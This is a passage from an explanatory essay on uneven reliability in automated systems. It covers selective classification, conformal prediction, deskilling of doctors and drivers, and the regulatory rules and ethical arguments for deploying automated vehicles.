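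Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in real data in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They trained standard models on five datasets in which a shortcut was available, and measured each group's accuracy as the threshold rose. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but when the task was to recognise hair colour in celebrity photos, accuracy fell for the group where it was already lowest.

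Accuracy rose for every group on only one dataset, where the task was to judge how the meanings of two sentences were related. When the model answered half of the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. The gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

The worst groups contained unusually many confident mistakes. One dataset used chest X-rays to identify patients with fluid around the lung. A model can learn to look for the tube that doctors often use to treat this, the same kind of shortcut as the chest drain in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' study. It could then confidently classify a patient who has fluid but no tube as healthy, and so would not abstain. In this dataset, abstention sometimes raised and sometimes lowered accuracy for the worst group.

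Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to do about equally well on every group before letting them abstain. Accuracy then rose for every group as the models answered fewer cases. But this training requires group labels, which hidden groups don't have. More capable models haven't clearly solved the problem either, since the newer AI agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested weren't always better at recognising their own failures.

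A higher error rate among answered cases doesn't necessarily make a group worse off. In the invented example, the model gives the rare group 20 wrong answers instead of 40, because it declines to answer 60 of the 100 cases. Whether the group is better off depends on what happens to those 60.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed success rate

*Conformal prediction* produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a rate the developer chooses. To get a rate of 90%, a developer can proceed as follows:

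1. Take 99 cases with known answers that the model didn't see in training.
2. Score how poorly the right answer fits the model's output in each case, for example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave it.
3. Sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as a cutoff.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

If the new case comes from the same mix as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which fall within the cutoff. This holds however accurate the model is, though a bad model will need larger sets. The guarantee no longer applies if the mix of cases changes, as it can with a new hospital or a different season.

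With a cutoff of 0.8, the set includes every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 20%. A clear X-ray may produce a set of one diagnosis and an unclear X-ray a set of three, so a hospital could send the unclear X-rays to a doctor. But the 90% is an average over all the sets. If half of the sets contain a single diagnosis and the larger sets are never wrong, all the errors are in the single-diagnosis sets, which are wrong 20% of the time.

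The guarantee is also an average over conditions. A method can be right for 95% of cases in nine-tenths of use and only 45% in the rest:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

A 90% guarantee for each patient would be better. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from the known result that exact guarantees of this kind are impossible without assumptions about the data. When patients differ by continuous measurements, such as blood pressure, no earlier patient exactly matches a new one. Unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, a method can guarantee coverage for every patient only by giving prediction sets too large to be useful.

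Barber and colleagues therefore studied weaker guarantees. One would limit the error rate in every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases, even if nobody has identified the group. A developer can keep the rate in each such group to 10% by lowering the overall error rate to 1%, because even if all the errors fall in one group, its error rate is at most 0.01 / 0.10 = 10%. This requires much larger prediction sets, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method free of assumptions can do much better.

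Developers can do better for groups they name in advance. If the groups don't overlap, developers can calculate a separate cutoff for each. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) extended this to overlapping groups, such as women and patients over 80. Its method fits a cutoff that depends on which groups a case belongs to, so that the sets reach the chosen rate in every named group.

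This doesn't protect a group that nobody has named, such as the patients without chest drains. It also works badly for small groups. With fewer than nine known cases in a group, a separate 90% cutoff has to include every possible answer. With exactly nine, the cutoff is the highest of the nine scores, and there is a 13% chance (0.8 to the ninth power) that the sets will contain the right answer less than 80% of the time.

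### The person who takes over

Cases that a system declines are often hard for people too. In the invented example of abstention, the model would have got 60 of the 500 declined cases wrong. If doctors get 15% of them wrong, they make 75 errors, and the total number of errors rises from 85 to 100. The rare group still benefits, with 29 errors instead of 40, but the common group has 71 instead of 45. A hospital therefore needs to know how well its doctors do on the declined cases, which it can't learn from their average over all patients.

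Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist writing mainly about industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can also make people worse at taking over. Designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks. Operators get less practice, so their skills fade. When they have to step in, something has probably gone wrong, and they need more skill than usual.

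They also need to know what is happening. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its state. Someone who has only been watching an automatic system lacks this knowledge in an emergency. Bainbridge also cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happened.

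A driver has far less time to react than a plant operator. At 65 mph, a car travels 145 metres in five seconds. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the driver who was supposed to supervise it had been looking at a phone, according to the NTSB. This is only one crash, but it fits Bainbridge's argument about monitoring. A driver supervising a system like Tesla's has the same task and has to notice many of its mistakes without a warning.

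Recent rules rely less on the driver. China will require a car to bring itself to a minimal risk condition if a person doesn't respond to its request to take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The requirement applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. The UN regulation requires the system to check that the person is ready before handing over control, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. The EU regulation allows vehicles with both driverless and manual modes to switch between them only when stationary.

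This is close to what Bainbridge recommended. She thought a system should shut itself down when that is simple and cheap, and that people should take over only when they have time to work out what is happening. A robotaxi can usually shut down by stopping at the kerb, but an aircraft can't stop in flight.

### Endoscopists without their software

Medicine provides some direct evidence on whether people get worse at a task after using automation. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without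 it in the three months after, when it was on some days and off others.

The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

The doctors may have become worse at searching without help, but the patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. With AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had the software. The AI might have only partly made up for a loss of skill, or fewer of the new patients might have had adenomas.

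The speed of the drop is also surprising. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. They seem more likely to have become less attentive than to have forgotten how to find an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI may leave doctors less focused and motivated when they work without it.

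A later trial in Norway found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
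|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept part of their improvement, but most of that gain disappears after adjustment for differences in the patients and doctors. For experienced doctors, the trial's confidence interval includes a drop of about 5 percentage points. AI hadn't helped them find more polyps, so they may never have come to depend on it. The trial is therefore less reassuring about doctors who rely on the software than about those who get little from it.

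If the Polish drop is real, the doctors' old detection rate would overstate how well they can replace the software when it is off. Hospitals can check this by continuing to measure unassisted detection after they introduce AI. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators take manual control for a short period each shift to keep up their skills. The Polish doctors had whole days without AI, which would not have been enough if their detection did fall.

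## Rules for deciding whether to deploy

Limits and fallbacks reduce the harm a system does, but somebody still has to decide whether the remaining harm is acceptable. One rule allows a system once it causes less harm overall than people do. A second also requires it to be no worse than people in any important condition. A third requires it to match a careful driver instead of an average one, and a fourth requires the company to give a reasoned argument that the risks are acceptable.

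These rules can give different answers for the same machine. In the worked example, the machine has 1 crash per million miles on dry roads, 4 on wet roads and 60 in work zones, while human drivers have 4, 8 and 10. The totals below are per 100 million miles of all driving.

| Rule | Machine drives everywhere | People drive the work zones |
|---|---|---|
| Better average | Allowed: 186 crashes instead of 442 | Allowed: 136 crashes instead of 442 |
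| No important condition worse | Refused because of work zones | Allowed |
| Careful and competent driver | Refused if work zones count separately | Allowed if it matches careful drivers on wet roads |
| No unreasonable risk | Hard to justify | Depends on how reliably it stays out |

### A better average

*Positive risk balance* is the requirement that a system cause less harm overall than the people it replaces. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) notes that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took this position in 2017, when it made deployment conditional on cars being demonstrably safer than human drivers.

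The rule allows the machine on every road because it is 58% better on average. The company could still limit the machine's use in work zones, which would prevent another 50 crashes, but the rule gives it no reason to do so.

### No important condition worse than people

Koopman and Widen apply a version of this rule to groups of people, because they want limits on who gets hurt as well as less harm overall. In the example, the rule keeps the machine out of work zones but allows it on wet roads, where it has half as many crashes as people. This works well if the machine can reliably stay out of work zones. If it can't, a strict regulator would have to keep it off every road. That would prevent 50 crashes in work zones but lead to 256 more crashes in total.

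The decision to deploy also depends on how finely the regulator divides the conditions. If nearly all the work-zone crashes happen in a tenth of work zones, the machine could drive in the rest. But if the regulator divides the conditions finely enough, any machine will look worse than people in some of them, if only by chance, so the regulator should choose the important conditions before seeing the results.

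A deployment rule also has to set the burden of proof. A regulator who demands statistical proof about deaths in every rare condition will refuse nearly everything, because no fleet can drive far enough to provide it. Allowing each condition until the data look bad would mean that problems in work zones, for example, were found only after crashes. Deliberately testing the vehicles in the chosen conditions is a workable compromise, though such tests measure behaviour better than deaths.

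### A careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard than the safety of the average driver. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, points out that average drivers include people who are drunk, distracted or careless.

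Suppose careful drivers crash half as often as average drivers in every condition, with 2 crashes per million miles on dry roads, 4 on wet roads and 5 in work zones. The machine crashes less often than they do on dry roads, equally often on wet roads and 12 times as often in work zones. Its overall average is still lower, at 1.86 crashes per million miles against their 2.21. A regulator who looks only at the average can therefore miss a dangerous condition even when holding the machine to this higher standard.

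The draft principles mostly avoid letting a good average hide particular failures, because they judge behaviour instead of crash rates. A vehicle should obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks, adapt to the weather, respond safely to instructions from emergency services and operate only within its limits. A vehicle that mishandles roadworks would fail this standard whatever its average crash rate. Any comparison with human drivers should also use data from comparable places and circumstances, and from drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

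The department considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions. Trials in Britain are too small to produce statistically significant results, and crash data arrive too late for a decision made before launch. Risk also varies by road type, and some police records are unreliable. These are good reasons not to demand crash statistics from a new service, but they will be much weaker once a fleet has driven for several years.

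Judging vehicles by their behaviour also has a weakness, because a test covers only the situations its designers include. Emergency braking systems, for example, have passed night tests and then failed to react to reflective clothing. A vehicle that behaves like a careful driver in tests may therefore be less safe than one on the road, contrary to what the department assumes.

"Careful and competent" is also vague. The department found no clear definition in the replies to an earlier call for evidence, although people readily gave examples of such driving. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark for automated lane-keeping systems, namely a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

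### A safety case

Sidley defines a *safety case* as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The UN's new rules use a safety case, rather than a single performance figure, to establish that a system poses no unreasonable risk. A company might claim that its cars don't endanger road workers, divide this into smaller claims about maps, sensors and braking, and give evidence for each.

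The main claim for the invented machine would probably be that it stays out of work zones. Suppose it avoids 90% of work-zone miles and people drive those. Over 100 million miles of driving on all roads, people would have 9 crashes in work zones and the machine would have 6. That makes 15, compared with 10 if people drove all the work-zone miles. If the machine avoids 99%, the total is 10.5. Somebody still has to judge whether the extra half a crash is reasonable when the machine prevents 306 crashes on other roads, and the rule doesn't include a method for doing so.

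A safety case can cover conditions without crash data, and the company has to explain why it thinks those conditions are safe. But the company writes the argument and can choose favourable evidence, so it matters who else reads it. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, objected that a draft of the American SELF DRIVE Act didn't require companies to routinely submit their safety cases to the regulator.

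### What waiting could cost

Every rule stricter than a better average may delay a system that would save lives. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report, compared a policy of allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In outline, the calculation for each year is:

road deaths = (human miles × human death rate) + (automated miles × automated death rate)

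The rates and the shares of miles change from year to year. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* used a model to compare 500 scenarios that differed in how the cars arrived, spread and improved. The 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all of the scenarios in the short term, and in all of them in the long term. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the policy could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

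A rough calculation shows where numbers that large come from. If human driving would kill 35,000 people a year, cars that are 10% safer and do a fifth of the driving would save 700 lives a year (0.2 × 0.1 × 35,000). Cars that are 90% safer and do four-fifths of it would save 25,200. Most of the benefit of starting early therefore comes from reaching the later stage sooner, which happens because the cars improve with experience on the road and people get used to them.

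The benefit of deploying early depends heavily on there being no backlash. By the same numbers, if early crashes frightened the public or regulators so badly that the cars stayed at the first stage for five extra years, the delay would lead to about 122,500 more deaths, as many as early deployment would prevent in 175 years at its initial rate. Such a reaction is possible. Shariff and colleagues report that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose in polls from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, just after Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. But the fear did not stop Waymo from growing, so a lasting backlash is far from certain.

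Steady improvement is also less certain in a particular condition than on average. Waymo corrected its construction-zone software twice, but its cars kept entering closed lanes. A model with one death rate for all automated driving would still show progress if the cars were getting safer elsewhere.

The RAND comparison also leaves out the option that prevents the most crashes in the worked example, which is to deploy the machine at once but keep it out of work zones. The machine is 58% safer than people, so it could start at once under the 10% policy but would have to wait under the 75% policy. The study is good evidence against waiting for near-perfection, but not against limiting where a system may operate.

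### Koopman's objections to relying on the average

Koopman objects that a system can lower total deaths and still shift risk onto vulnerable people. For example, a hypothetical system could halve road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths. Someone who favors judging by the average could reply that pedestrians also ride in cars and so share the benefit, but this is less persuasive for people who seldom ride in them, such as many children and very old people.

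The British draft principles partly reflect the objection, since they include avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". The word "disproportionate" still allows a small increase. So far, Waymo's cars have not raised the risk to pedestrians as a whole on the streets where they drive, and have 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than the human baseline. Nobody has published a similar figure for road workers.

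Koopman also argues that a good average doesn't excuse negligent driving. If a person drives through a line of cones and hits a worker, a court won't accept 30 years of safe driving as a defence. He thinks a company shouldn't be able to use its fleet's crash rate as a defence either.

One reply is that courts and regulators have different jobs. A court can make the company pay the injured worker while the regulator lets the fleet keep operating, because taking it off the road would lead to more injuries. Society already treats human drivers roughly this way, punishing individual negligence without banning driving.

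This works for an isolated mistake, but much less well for a fault the company already knows about. A person who drives into a closure has usually had a momentary lapse, whereas a fleet with a known fault will keep driving into closures until somebody changes the software or the operating limits. A company that keeps operating where the fault occurs is choosing to do so, and California's freeway order treated Waymo's repeated entries in much the same way.

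### Total harm and each person's own risk

The risk to road workers shows why this disagreement is partly ethical and not just about data. Suppose 10,000 people together travel 100 million miles a year, 50 of them are road workers, and one in 50 work-zone crashes hits a worker. Human drivers would have 10 work-zone crashes a year and hit 0.2 workers on average, while the machine, if used everywhere, would have 60 and hit 1.2. Switching to the machine would therefore prevent 257 crashes of other kinds each year but injure one more worker.

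Someone who wants the least total harm will approve deployment, because the machine does less harm even if hitting a worker counts as much as 100 ordinary crashes. The people who would have been in those 257 crashes matter as much as the worker, though nobody knows in advance who they are.

Someone who compares the risks to each individual may refuse to deploy the machine. Deploying it raises a worker's chance of being hit from 0.4% to 2.4% a year. Banning it raises each traveller's risk of a crash by about 2.6 percentage points, but most of those crashes are minor and the traveller is inside a car. A single worker therefore seems to have a stronger complaint than a single traveller. But there are 200 times as many travellers as workers, and the two views differ over whether many small complaints can together outweigh a serious one.

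The worker is also worse off than the passengers, who choose to ride in a robotaxi and get a cheaper or easier trip. A worker who drives a pickup to the site gets little from robotaxis and has no say in whether one drives into the coned-off area.

Both views have troubling implications when taken to the extreme. Counting only totals would let a small group face almost any danger if enough other people gained slightly. But a strict ban on raising anyone's risk would stop ambulances from driving fast, and it would have blocked weaker air bags if they had protected children but put unbelted adults at greater risk.

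In this example, both views can support keeping the machine out of work zones, because doing so gives the lowest total and leaves the workers no worse off. The views conflict when the only workable limit is so broad that it causes more crashes than it prevents. The first view would support dropping that limit, while the second might justify keeping it to protect the workers. The practical remedy is a narrower limit, such as one based on live data about lane closures. The ethical disagreement matters less as the limits become more precise.

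### Why people demand more than a better average

Most people say they wouldn't ride in a self-driving car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. Shariff and colleagues asked 1,745 Americans how much safer the car would have to be, and only 11% would ride in one that avoided 10% of the average driver's accidents.

One explanation is that people think they drive very well. The median respondent in that survey thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. That scale didn't let anyone rate themselves below average, so the researchers asked another 896 people to rank themselves against other American drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of them. In both surveys, people who rated themselves more highly also wanted the car to be safer.

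People also held machines to a higher standard than they held other people. In a third study, 1,925 respondents wanted, on average, a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. The researchers told half of them that most people overrate their own driving. This lowered their self-ratings by about 12 points and reduced what they demanded of a human driver, but had no detectable effect on what they demanded of a car. Inflated self-ratings may therefore not be the main reason people demand so much of self-driving cars.

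Part of the reason may be that people dislike harm from safety devices. Shariff and colleagues cite experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. The second vaccine has the lower expected harm unless the harm it causes is more than about a hundred times as bad as a failure to protect.

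These surveys are weak evidence about what regulators should require. Respondents were answering about imaginary rides, and people may behave differently when a real robotaxi is cheap and nearby. They were also answering as passengers. A passenger who doesn't trust the car can decline the ride, but a road worker or pedestrian has no such choice, so it would be more useful to know what risk bystanders accept.

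The British government's workshops found moderate support for the careful-and-competent standard, and participants liked it more once they understood that it was higher than the standard of the average driver.

### What approval rules require in late 2026

None of the main rules on automated driving sets a maximum failure rate for each condition, but several require evidence about how a vehicle behaves in particular conditions. Before launch, that evidence is easier to obtain than a failure rate for each condition.

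The United Nations vehicle forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules combine a safety case with the careful-and-competent standard. Manufacturers must test the systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor them after launch (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Draft guidance separates ordinary, critical and failure situations. The British government expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027.

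The EU supported the UN rules and already has its own regulation from 2022, with its list of conditions that a vehicle must recognise.

Britain's draft principles come closest to requiring that automated and human driving be compared condition by condition, because they require any human baseline to come from comparable circumstances. They were open for comment until 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government issues permits for driverless passenger services, but in London it also needs the consent of the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that no such service had started there, and the committee was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's streets.

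The United States has no federal standard for how well an automated car drives. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes a proposal to stop requiring brake pedals in cars that no human will drive. The cars would still have to stop within the same distance, but NHTSA treats whether they brake at the right moment as a separate question. The American delegation voted for the UN rules, but they have no legal force in the United States until NHTSA writes its own rules.

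NHTSA plans to fill part of this gap by identifying the driving skills an automated vehicle needs and designing tests for them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, described the plan after the failures around construction zones and school buses, and he hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such tests could require a vehicle to pass in each condition, just as the federal braking rule for ordinary cars requires them to pass in darkness, though NHTSA has proposed delaying that rule.

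Congress has considered a safety case for driverless trucks. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, describe a bill that would make manufacturers show that a truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one. (Despite the title, only a House committee had approved it, by 62 votes to 2.)

California goes further than the federal government by requiring a safety case and at least 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one, before a company can deploy driverless cars commercially. According to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, the testing has to take place throughout the intended operational design domain. But mileage on this scale reveals little about a rare condition. If work zones make up 1% of the 100,000 miles, the invented machine would drive 1,000 miles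 in them and have 0.06 crashes on average, so it would very probably have no crashes there.

The state's powers after launch are more useful for such conditions. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a company needs an amended permit for any of seven kinds of change, including to the days it operates. The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, location and speed, or the weather in which it drives, to exclude a condition without withdrawing the whole service.
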